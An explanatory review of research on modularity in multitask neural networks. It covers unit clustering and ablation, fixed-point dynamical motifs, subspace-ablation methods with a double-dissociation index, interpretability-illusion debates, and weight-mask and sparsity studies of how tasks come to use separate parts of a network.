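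The tanh and rectified tanh networks in this comparison all had a "gated" architecture, in which extra units control how quickly each activation changes, because no plain recurrent network with either function learned all 20 tasks. Architecture made little difference among the softplus and ReLU networks, so it probably does not explain the difference between activation functions.

Yang and colleagues emphasised that softplus and ReLU have no upper limit, but left the reason for the difference open. Driscoll and colleagues point instead to the fact that softplus and ReLU outputs are never negative. They measured how many entries in a network's table of variances were below 15% of the unit's maximum. Many entries were this low in networks with non-negative activations, but not in tanh networks.

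Rectified tanh has an upper limit but is never negative, so it can help test the two ideas separately. It resembles tanh in Yang and colleagues' count of clusters, but softplus in Driscoll and colleagues' count of small entries. These are different measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether having an upper limit or never being negative matters more for clustering.

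Driscoll and colleagues suggest that a network performs best when computations that might interfere occupy perpendicular subspaces. If so, it matters whether activations can be negative. With two units, the patterns (*a*₁, *a*₂) and (*b*₁, *b*₂) are perpendicular if *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = 0. If activations can be negative, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and both units are active in both patterns. If activations can't be negative, neither product can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both products are zero, which means no unit is active in both patterns.

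When activations are non-negative, computations that use separate directions also use separate units. Driscoll and colleagues found similar relationships between task periods in their tanh networks, which suggests that the clusters existed but did not align with single units, an idea that Saha and colleagues pursued in 2026. Ablating sets of units in a tanh network could therefore damage every task even if the computations were separable.

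### Fixed points

Yang and colleagues' ablations impaired particular sets of tasks but did not explain why. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues studied how a network's state changes during a trial. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, so the state follows the same rule until the next period begins. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

Suppose a network has one unit, and its new activation is half its old one plus 1. An activation of 2 stays at 2, and an activation of 4 moves to 3, then 2.5, and so on towards 2, so 2 is a stable fixed point. If the new activation is instead 1.5 times the old one minus 1, then 2 is still a fixed point, but it is unstable, because an activation of 2.1 moves away from it to 2.15 and then 2.225.

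With many units, a fixed point can be stable in some directions and unstable in others. Near the point, numbers called eigenvalues work like the 0.5 and the 1.5. An eigenvalue below 1 pulls the state toward the point along its direction, one above 1 pushes it away, and one of about 1 leaves it where it is.

A ring attractor is a ring of fixed points that pulls the network's state onto the ring but doesn't push it along the ring, so the state's position there can store a direction, such as 70°, after the stimulus has gone. An unstable fixed point can serve as a decision boundary, because states on either side of it move apart. Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carries out a computation.

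In a network trained only on MemoryPro, a trial went as follows:

1. **Context.** With the rule and fixation inputs on, the state settled at a stable fixed point in the middle of a ring of fixed points.
2. **Stimulus.** The stimulus changed the inputs and therefore the fixed points. The state moved towards one whose location depended on the direction of the stimulus.
3. **Memory.** The inputs returned to their context values, so the original fixed points returned too. But the state now started away from the middle, and it settled on the ring.
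4. **Response.** The fixation input went off and the ring rotated, so that the position of the state on the ring now affected the outputs.

To check whether the rings in the memory and response periods were really the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the inputs of the two periods:

*u* = (1 − α) *u*_memory + α *u*_response

Driscoll and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at every step. In this case, only the fixation input changes, falling from 1 to 0. If the fixed points move gradually and stay equally stable, the two periods share a motif. If they change abruptly, for example by appearing, disappearing or becoming unstable, there is a bifurcation, and the team treats the motifs as distinct. Here the team found an approximate ring at every step.

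The same method can compare tasks by interpolating between their rule inputs. This was done in a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. At the midpoint, both rule inputs are 0.5, a combination that never occurred in training. During the stimulus period, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them at every mixture of the rule inputs. The unstable point shifted as the mixture changed, so the same stimulus moved the network's state to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti.

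From then on, both tasks used the same ring, and the position on it depended on the response direction. A stimulus at 90° in MemoryPro and one at 270° in MemoryAnti would therefore lead to roughly the same position. The network handled the "anti" part while the stimulus was on, then stored and output the direction in the same way for both tasks.

Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in networks that were nearly ten times larger and trained without noise, so the sharing did not depend on a shortage of units. The arrangement of the fixed points varied between networks. The researchers suggest that the sharing comes from the overlapping steps in the tasks, and that the way gradient descent learns could also contribute.

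A network trained on all 15 tasks shared structure between some tasks but not others. Two matching tasks depended on which half of the circle a stimulus was in, and both stored this category using the same two stable points. Two integration tasks, one for each modality, shared a ring. But when Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between DelayAnti and ReactPro during the stimulus period, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new location and its stability changed.

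A smooth path is stronger evidence for sharing than a break is against it, because Driscoll and colleagues tested only a straight line between each pair of inputs, and they acknowledge that another path might be smooth. They also had to choose which fixed point to follow, since there could be hundreds of them. They usually chose the one nearest the network's state at the end of the period.

### Ablating a motif

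Driscoll and colleagues then ablated clusters in a 15-task network with 128 units. They had grouped the units by their variance in each task period, and they set a cluster's outputs to zero for the whole trial. They present six ablations in detail:

| What the ablated cluster handles | Example of a task that needs it | Example of a task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | MemoryPro, MemoryAnti | ReactPro |
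| Anti stimulus | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 | Integration, modality 1 | Integration, modality 2 |
| Modality 2 | Integration, modality 2 | Integration, modality 1 |
| Memory for a category | Category matching | Integration, modality 1 |
| Memory for a direction | Integration, modality 1 | Category matching |

Ablating the delayed-response cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points of the stimulus period hardly moved, but in the response period the ring barely rotated, so the state could not drive the outputs properly. The network may still have stored the right direction without being able to report it, which accuracy alone could not have distinguished from forgetting.

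Ablating the anti cluster damaged performance on MemoryAnti but left the fixed points and trajectories of MemoryPro almost unchanged. The fixed-point analysis links the damage to the computation that only the Anti tasks need. This makes it less likely that MemoryAnti is just the more fragile task, which the single dissociation could mean on its own.

Ablating the modality 1 and modality 2 clusters produces a double dissociation between the two integration tasks. This dissociation separates the handling of two kinds of input. It does not have to mean that each task has its own system, which is the textbook reading, because both tasks store a direction on the same ring and may share most of the processing that follows the stimulus.

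MemoryAnti likewise has no module of its own. It uses an anti cluster, a memory cluster and a delayed-response cluster, all of which other tasks also use. In an ablation matrix, its column would contain several large losses, but no row would have a large loss for MemoryAnti alone. The modules are easier to recognise by comparing rows, because the tasks that fail together when a cluster is ablated share a step.

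ReactAnti and two of the matching tasks were exceptions, with periods that did not cluster with those of any other task. These periods could be true task modules or steps that only one of the 15 tasks happened to need.

Driscoll and colleagues chose the clusters by variance, not by the damage that ablating them caused, but their six examples cover only eight of the 26 clusters they labelled, including two pairs that they merged. They describe the link between clusters and motifs as a limitation that needs further work, so some clusters may not correspond to a single motif.

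### Learning a new task from old parts

If the modules are steps that tasks share, a network should be able to learn a new combination of familiar steps without changing its recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the existing weights. They trained only the weights from a new rule input, one weight per recurrent unit, and the networks learned MemoryAnti.

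They also varied the tasks used in the first stage, with five networks for each set:

| First-stage tasks | Learning MemoryAnti through the rule input |
|---|---|
| All the others | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Slow and variable |
| None | Slow or unsuccessful |

The second and third sets contain two tasks each, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference. The third set lacks an Anti task. Interpolation showed that networks trained on the second set reused the anti motif from DelayAnti and the memory motif from MemoryPro.

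Some networks in the third group eventually learned MemoryAnti by forming a new anti motif through the rule weights alone, so learning the task doesn't prove that a network reused existing motifs. The speed of learning and the fixed points are better evidence of reuse.

Yang and colleagues had found an even simpler kind of recombination that needed no extra training. They name the tasks differently, and "Go" means a response towards the stimulus. When they switched on the rule inputs for Anti and Delayed Go together and set the rule input for Go to −1, the network performed Delayed Anti well, as if it had added "delayed" to "anti". The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks.

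The shared subspaces that Tafazoli and colleagues found in monkeys suggest that animals may reuse parts in a similar way.

### Clusters that do a bit of everything

The result was less orderly in a network of spiking neurons, which send brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous numbers. In *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) trained such networks on 12 tasks, made up of six types of decision, memory and response task, each in two modalities. They clustered the neurons by average firing rate in each task. In a network of 256 neurons, they ablated each cluster and also ran each cluster alone by switching off the outputs of all the others.

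Running a cluster alone tests whether it is sufficient for a task, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary. Running clusters alone can therefore reveal duplicates, which look unimportant when researchers ablate them one at a time. But an isolated cluster loses its usual input from the rest of the network, so its failure at a task may partly reflect abnormal activity.

Pugavko and colleagues found that some tasks depended strongly on one or a few clusters. For example, cluster 13 was especially important for a delayed response to a stimulus in modality 1. For other tasks, such as a simple response in the same modality, ablating different clusters did similar damage. Cluster 1 mattered most for nearly every task and performed fairly well alone compared with the other clusters. The importance of a cluster could change considerably between the two versions of a task, which differed only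 in modality.

The training objective also affected how the neurons specialised. When Pugavko and colleagues trained networks only to reduce errors, about half of the neurons were silent. The rest were active mainly during either the stimulus or the response, and this division was nearly the same in every task. When they added a penalty on firing rates above 30 spikes per second, almost all the neurons became active and many took part in several tasks. The ablations used a network trained with this penalty.

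It is hard to say why this network was less cleanly divided than those of Yang and Driscoll, because it differed from them in its neurons, tasks, penalty and clustering method. Clustering by average firing rate may group neurons differently from clustering by variance, which misses constant activity. Applying both methods to the same network would show how much of the difference comes from how the neurons were grouped.

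### Shared and specialised clusters in economic choice

More recently, Battista and colleagues tested the approach in their networks of excitatory and inhibitory units, which learned by trial and error from rewards. They trained 20 networks on all five of their economic tasks. All 20 completed over 99% of trials without breaking fixation and chose the best offer in over 90% of them.

They ablated each of the clusters that they had found from the units' task variances:

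| Cluster ablated | Sequential task | Ternary task | Other three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Impaired | Largely intact | Largely intact |
| Ternary | Largely intact | Impaired | Largely intact |
| Shared | Severely impaired | Severely impaired | Severely impaired |

This is a double dissociation between the sequential and ternary tasks, alongside a cluster that every task needs. Since the ablations removed whole clusters, it can't be explained by both tasks drawing on the same two clusters in different amounts. (Another cluster could still have compensated for one of the losses.)

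Battista and colleagues also grouped neurons by what each represented during a choice. In a task with uncertain rewards, silencing the inhibitory neurons that encoded the choice reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory ones. The connections suggest that the options compete, with excitatory neurons for one option driving inhibitory neurons that suppress the excitatory neurons for the other. Some neurons became less active as an offer's value rose, and silencing these impaired choices in all five tasks.

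Separate tests supported a division into shared and additional steps. Battista and colleagues trained other networks on one task each and tested them on the rest without further training. Networks trained on the ternary task, which has three options, could also make simpler choices between two. Networks trained only on the simplest task failed at the sequential task.

The sequential cluster looks more like a module for a whole task than anything in the table of motifs above. But the sequential task was the only one of the five that required the network to remember an offer, so these ablations can't show whether the cluster is specific to that task or to memory. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, where many tasks required memory, the memory clusters served several of them. Adding a second memory task to the economic set, such as a choice among three offers shown one after another, would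 help settle this. If ablating the sequential cluster impaired both tasks, "memory" would better describe its function.

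## Can tasks be separable when no single unit is specialised?

Tasks in a tanh network may be separable along directions in activation space even though most units contribute to several tasks. Ablating units can't reveal this, so researchers have to ablate directions instead.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the term to Rigotti and colleagues, who used it to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex during a complex task.

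The mixing can be linear or non-linear. Let *u* and *v* be two variables that are each −1 or 1. If one unit outputs *u* + *v* and another outputs *u* − *v*, both mix the variables linearly, and a later unit can recover *u* by adding their outputs or *v* by subtracting them. A unit that outputs the product *uv* mixes them non-linearly, and later layers could not have obtained *uv* from a weighted sum of *u* and *v*. According to *Neural population coding*, the main benefit of non-linear mixing is that it raises the number of dimensions in the activity, so simple linear readouts can extract more from it.

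The amount of mixing can change with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that prefrontal selectivity went from random and non-linearly mixed to minimal and structured over days of learning a task.

A related idea about artificial networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, 2022) gives a reason to expect this in large language models, which store information about more people of modest prominence than they presumably have neurons. The overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a network in the toy model could represent more features when each was active less often.

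Superposition limits how well ablation can separate features. Three directions in a plane can be at most 120° apart, so removing the activity along one of them also removes a quarter of each of the other two signals. Changing the coordinates doesn't help, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. Two tasks in a network of 256 units have far more dimensions available.

### Ablating a direction

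Suppose two units carry a signal *a* for task A along the direction (1, 1) and a signal *b* for task B along (1, −1), so their activations are (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). The rest of the network reads *a* as half the sum of the two activations and *b* as half the difference. The table shows the values it reads after each ablation if *a* is 3 and *b* is 1.

| Ablated | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B |
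|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | (4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Ablating unit 1 changes the readings to (*a* − *b*)/2 and (*b* − *a*)/2, so each task's reading becomes half its own signal minus half the other task's. An ablation matrix for single units would therefore show two shared units and no modules. Ablating the direction (1, 1) means subtracting the activity along it, which here is (3, 3). This removes task A's signal and leaves task B's unchanged.

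In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. Saha and colleagues developed a method to search for them.

### Three kinds of transformation

The method looks for a matrix *Q* that turns the list of activations *h* into a new list, *z* = *Qh*. The first block of numbers in *z* corresponds to a subspace for task A, the next to a subspace for task B, and the rest to a residual subspace for everything else. Without the residual, every dimension would have to belong to one of the two tasks, even if it served both or neither.

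Saha and colleagues compare three families of transformation, each of which contains the one before it:

| Transformation | What it can do | Signals it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the units | A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes, keeping them perpendicular | A along (1, 1), B along (1, −1) |
| Invertible | Also stretch and slant the axes | A along (1, 0), B along (1, 1) |

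The signals in the last row are 45° apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis. The activations are (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*a* + *b*, *b*), so *h*₁ − *h*₂ = *a* and *h*₂ = *b*. The transformation *z* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂, *h*₂) therefore separates the signals. Setting the first entry of *z* to zero and transforming back gives (*b*, *b*), which is task B's signal alone.

An invertible transformation has to magnify the small difference between two nearly parallel directions to separate them, so its stretching needs a limit. The condition number of *Q* is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for the transformation above. If it is very large, zeroing one subspace can produce activations far outside the network's usual range, so Saha and colleagues penalise large condition numbers.

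They train *Q* together with two linear readouts, *f*_A and *f*_B, to minimise

error of *f*_A(*z*_A) on task A + error of *f*_B(*z*_B) on task B + λ × penalty

where the penalty keeps *Q* within its family. This objective rewards each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't directly reward a subspace for being useless to the other task. However, Saha and colleagues also scored *Q* every 100 rounds of training on a rough measure of dissociation, and kept the version with the best score. The search therefore favoured separation to some extent.

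To ablate task A's block in the running network, the experimenter then computes *z* = *Qh* at every time step, sets the block to zero, transforms back with *Q*⁻¹, and lets the network continue from the resulting state. Saha and colleagues measured accuracy under this ablation on 500 new trials of each task.

### The double-dissociation index

They summarise the four losses in one number. The intended losses are the loss on A from ablating A's subspace and the loss on B from ablating B's. The collateral losses are the loss on each task from ablating the other's subspace. The double-dissociation index is

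DDI = max(smaller intended loss − larger collateral loss, 0)

One of their experiments provides an example. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from macaques that judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. The signals for colour, motion and choice were intermixed in single prefrontal neurons but separable across the population. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a version of this task, in which a context input indicates whether to report colour or motion. The average accuracies with invertible transformations were:

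| Ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual subspace | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is about three-quarters of the practical maximum, since guessing gives 50% on this task and the index could therefore hardly exceed 0.37. With permutations and rotations, the index stayed near zero for every subspace size tested. The residual affects both tasks about equally, so it contains something that both use.

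The index is stricter than requiring both specificity gaps to be positive, because it also compares losses on different tasks. Suppose the intended losses are 25 points on A and 60 on B, and the collateral losses are 5 on A and 30 on B. Each task loses more from its own ablation than from the other's, with gaps of 20 and 30 points, but the index is max(25 − 30, 0) = 0. The index can therefore be zero even when there is a weak double dissociation, especially if one task is fragile.

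### Anti and decision tasks

The main test compared the Anti task with the decision task, which Saha and colleagues call DM1, in networks of 256 units. They classed a unit as specialised if its fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5. By this standard 74% of the units were specialised in a softplus network but only 30% in a tanh network. The ablations gave these values of the index:

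| How the subspaces were found | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking units by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal transformation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the most specialised units impaired other tasks too much for the index to rise above zero. Learning a permutation, to find a better assignment of units than the ranking gives, hardly helped. But a rotation produced a substantial double dissociation. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that tanh networks have functional structure that doesn't align with single units.

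The separation in the tanh network is incomplete. A response counts as correct if it is within 36° of the target, so random directions would be correct about 20% of the time, and a network with accuracy near 100% could reach an index of about 0.8. Unlike the softplus network, the tanh network doesn't come close to that.

Small differences between the levels mean little. Every rotation is also an invertible transformation, so the best invertible transformation can't be worse than the best rotation. The softplus network's drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must therefore come from the search or from measurement noise. The invertible figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results from several subspace sizes and limits on the condition number.

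### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues applied the same three families to pretrained vision and language models, but did not measure behaviour after ablation. They trained the transformations on pairs of examples that share one property. The vision pairs showed either the same scene in different artistic styles or different scenes in the same style. The language pairs were either paraphrases or sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

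They then tested retrieval by finding each image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and counting how many had the same style. They divided the average count by the same average for neighbours in the content subspace, so a ratio of 1 means no selectivity. For the vision model Swin-Base, the ratio was 1.1 with a permutation, 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible transformation. The equivalent ratio for content rose from 1.0 to 2.6 and then 5.3. Most other vision models showed the same progression, but the ResNet family showed little separation with any transformation. In the language models, both grammar and meaning were much easier to separate with rotations than with permutations.

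According to the paper's abstract, content and style dissociate "under subspace ablation", as do syntax and semantics. The retrieval tests support the weaker claim that the model represents the two properties along different directions. They don't show that removing the content subspace would stop the model recognising objects but leave its judgements of texture intact. Saha and colleagues propose that experiment as a next step.

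Their colour and motion networks show why that experiment is necessary. Using linear regression, they found one direction that predicted the motion signal well (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted colour almost as well, but ablating either one changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Could the search create the separation?

An invertible transformation of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so perhaps it could separate almost any two tasks. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this:

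- **Random transformations.** In the colour and motion networks, the learned transformations had an average index of 0.261. Random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts had an average of 0.0009.
- **Shuffled answers.** When they retrained the transformations on shuffled answers, the average index was 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base likewise removed almost all selectivity.
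- **Overlapping tasks.** They compared the decision task with a version that adds a delay, and with a version that adds an irrelevant second set of stimuli. The index never exceeded 0.052 in either the softplus or the tanh network, even with the best settings.
- **Overlapping properties.** The method could not separate the content of an image of a digit from which digit it was, since the content determines the digit.

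The overlapping tasks are the most convincing control. Random transformations involve no search, and with shuffled answers there is nothing real for the search to find. For the overlapping tasks, the search was unrestricted and used correct answers, but it still found almost no dissociation. These tasks also have separate rule inputs, so a separate rule signal was not enough for the method to produce a dissociation.

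Restricting the search to linear transformations also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, then test the match by swapping activations. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, such transformations perfectly matched randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. The proof doesn't apply to linear transformations. But linearity is a substantive assumption, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some researchers consider arbitrary linear mappings too permissive and others too restrictive. A low index from a linear search can't rule out separation along curved surfaces.

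A linear search can still mislead in a way that none of these controls directly tests. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a network with three hidden units that copies its input *x*. The units' activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect it but is always 0, so *x* reaches the output only through unit 3.

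Ablating the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't involve unit 3, destroys the network's answer. If *x* is 4, the activations are (4, 0, 4), and subtracting the activity along that direction leaves (2, −2, 4), so the output is 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. The direction seems essential because it combines unit 1, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with unit 2, which can change the output. Ablating it turns the variation in unit 1 into an abnormal activation in unit 2.

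Makelov and colleagues mainly studied activation patching applied to a single direction instead of a whole unit. In GPT-2 small, they searched for a direction that encoded the order of two names in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

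In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that the results it describes are facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the test for illusions is faulty. When they applied the test to unit 3 in the three-unit network, removing the part that does not affect the output left only 20% of the patch's effect. The test would therefore reject the one unit that carries the signal.

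Their figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, restores the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy example, since rotating the hidden layer's axes can swap the two directions' roles. Their case for an illusion in GPT-2 is stronger because it also relies on evidence about whole components.

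They recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all the relevant information must pass. When they ran the same search there, they found a direction whose effect was nearly as large after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. The state of a recurrent network is a similar bottleneck, because it carries everything the network remembers from one time step to the next. Saha and colleagues' recurrent results are therefore less vulnerable than results from a search inside an MLP block would be, but they could still be affected.

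Comparing activations after the ablation with the network's normal range would be a useful check. In the three-unit example, ablation moves unit 2 to −2, although it is otherwise always 0. If ablating the Anti subspace produced similarly abnormal states, the double dissociation would show that an experimenter can disrupt Anti selectively, but not that the intact network performs Anti in that subspace.

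### What specialised units add

Even truly separate subspaces lack some advantages of specialised units. Saha and colleagues point out that specialised units can reduce wiring, because a later circuit that needs one function has to connect only to the units that perform it. Specialised units also help explain why local brain damage can impair one function and spare others, provided that neighbouring neurons do the same job. If the subspaces are spread over the same neurons, that damage would affect both functions.

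Artificial units have no physical neighbours, so separate subspaces may be enough for an experimenter who knows the transformation and wants to disable one function. Specialised units are more useful to an engineer who wants a smaller network, because the engineer can delete them, while removing a direction usually leaves every unit in use.

Specialised units also keep signals separate when the activation function is applied, because it acts on each unit individually. Suppose *a* is task A's signal and *b* is task B's. Two tanh units receive *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the readout for *a* is half the sum of their outputs. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the readout is 0.76. If *b* rises to 2, the readout falls to 0.12, although *a* hasn't changed. With a separate unit for each signal, it would stay at 0.76. The interference disappears if only one task's signal is present at a time, as when a rule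 input selects a single task per trial. A network that had to perform both tasks at once would therefore benefit more from separate units.

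## When does training give different tasks different parts?

The activation function affects whether separable computations end up in separate units, but it doesn't explain why training would separate two tasks. Researchers have looked for causes by varying the tasks, the layout of the inputs and outputs, and the number of units and connections available. Training sometimes separates even two copies of the same task, so a clean separation doesn't always mean that the tasks need different computations.

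### Finding the weights that a task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for separation among weights instead of units. They argue that units can merely carry signals while the weights do the computing. If two tasks used the same unit but different weights leading into it, ablating the unit would impair both tasks even though they share no computation.

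One method for finding a task's weights is to freeze a trained network and learn a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. A 1 keeps the weight and a 0 removes it. The method doesn't allow values in between, because those could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a choice between 0 and 1 doesn't allow any. The method therefore learns a probability of keeping each weight. Every weight has an adjustable number *l*, and the probability is σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*)), which rises from 0 to 1 as *l* increases. All the weights start with a probability of 0.9. At each training step, the method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, *U*₁ and *U*₂, and computes

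*s* = σ([*l* − ln(ln *U*₁ / ln *U*₂)] / τ)

This formula is called a Gumbel-sigmoid. The random term makes *s* exceed 0.5 with probability σ(*l*), and a smaller τ pushes *s* closer to 0 or 1. The network runs with *s* rounded to 0 or 1, so the mask is binary. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding, so training can still adjust *l* gradually.

The training objective also includes a sparsity penalty, α times the sum of the *l* values. The penalty lowers each *l* unless keeping that weight reduces the task's error enough to compensate. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

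A mask trained on task A identifies weights that are enough for A. To test whether only A needs them, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask so that it removes only those weights. If the network then fails at A but still performs task B, B doesn't need A's weights. They note that the test works only when the two sets of weights are entirely separate. If the tasks share even a few essential weights, B will fail too.

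Learning a mask is a kind of training, so it could find a subnetwork that performs A in a way the intact network doesn't. Inverting the mask is also a partial check on this, because if A fails without the chosen weights, the intact network probably needed at least some of them.

### Learning addition twice

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The network therefore partly separated the operations, although the layout encouraged sharing.

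The overlap is hard to judge because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the Jaccard index would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 in that case. They base their main conclusions on changes in performance, since it is unclear how much overlap to expect.

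When a feedforward network had only the weights for addition and the input specified multiplication, it tended to add. An LSTM, a recurrent network with extra units that control its memory, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

In another experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each pair. The same adder could compute both sums. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, because it could not use the same weights for both sums at once. The LSTM could have computed the sums one after the other. The intact networks were essentially perfect, compared with an accuracy of 1% for guessing.

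| Weights kept | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1's only | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except pair 1's | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Pair 2's only | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except pair 2's | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Removing each pair's weights in turn produces a strong double dissociation even though both tasks require addition, because the network learned addition separately for each task.

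Removing pair 1's weights hardly affected pair 2, which is more informative than pair 1's failure. The removal cuts the connections from pair 1's own input units, so pair 1 would probably fail whatever happened in the hidden layers. Pair 2 could also have failed if it had relied on the same hidden weights.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest this is because routing information is difficult in standard networks. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to bring each pair to the adder in the same code and then send the two sums to different outputs. But the weights that move the information also transform it, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different codes. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it only as a possibility.

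Training can also separate parts within a single task. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, using examples of every kind. They then trained a mask on a smaller set that included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. With only the remaining weights, the networks did much worse on the missing combinations, and in the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" action. The network seems to have used some weights only for particular combinations, even though all the combinations follow the same rules. Part of the drop might come from the penalty used in training the mask, which favors removing any weight that isn't needed for the smaller set.

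They also found weights specific to single classes in image classifiers, which researchers usually expect to rely on shared features. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and kept the output layer's mask fixed, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the omitted class fell sharply, while the other classes lost little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, a network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

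### A cost on every weight

If training duplicates a function because the network has more weights than it needs, penalizing weights might change which parts of the network each task uses. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tests such a penalty. The main network had three hidden layers of 300 units and received two 7-bit binary numbers, *a* and *b*. It computed five functions at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), each cut to its last seven bits. The tasks shared all their inputs, but each had its own seven output units.

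The researchers used an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the weights' average absolute size to the training objective. After training, they silenced each of the 194,700 weights in turn and measured the average squared change in each task's outputs. For every task, they selected the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any with a negligible effect. They then ran the network with only the selected weights and divided its accuracy by that of the full network. They trained 30 networks independently for each condition.

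Without the penalty, the weights selected for a task made up about a quarter of the network, as the selection rule implies, but only partly preserved performance on that task. With a moderate penalty, they preserved it much better. With a penalty five times as strong, they still performed close to the full network's level. There were also far fewer of them, because training had left less than a quarter of the network's weights with any measurable effect. The smallest subnetwork, for *a*(*a* + *b*), contained about 1% of the weights.

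The subnetworks were less selective than those in the double-addition experiment. In other networks, the researchers gave one task five times its usual weight during training. When that task was *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), the subnetworks' relative accuracy was 0.16 to 0.19 higher on their own tasks than on the others. The gap was much smaller for *a*² or *b*², so giving a task more weight did not reliably isolate it.

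These gaps look small partly because accuracy counts individual bits, so random guessing gets half of them right. If the full network gets 80% of the bits right, guessing gives a relative accuracy of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so the gap can hardly exceed 0.37. On the other hand, the researchers chose the weights and tested the subnetworks on the same examples, which may have made the subnetworks look better than they are. The test also shows only that the selected weights are enough for a task, not that the task needs them.

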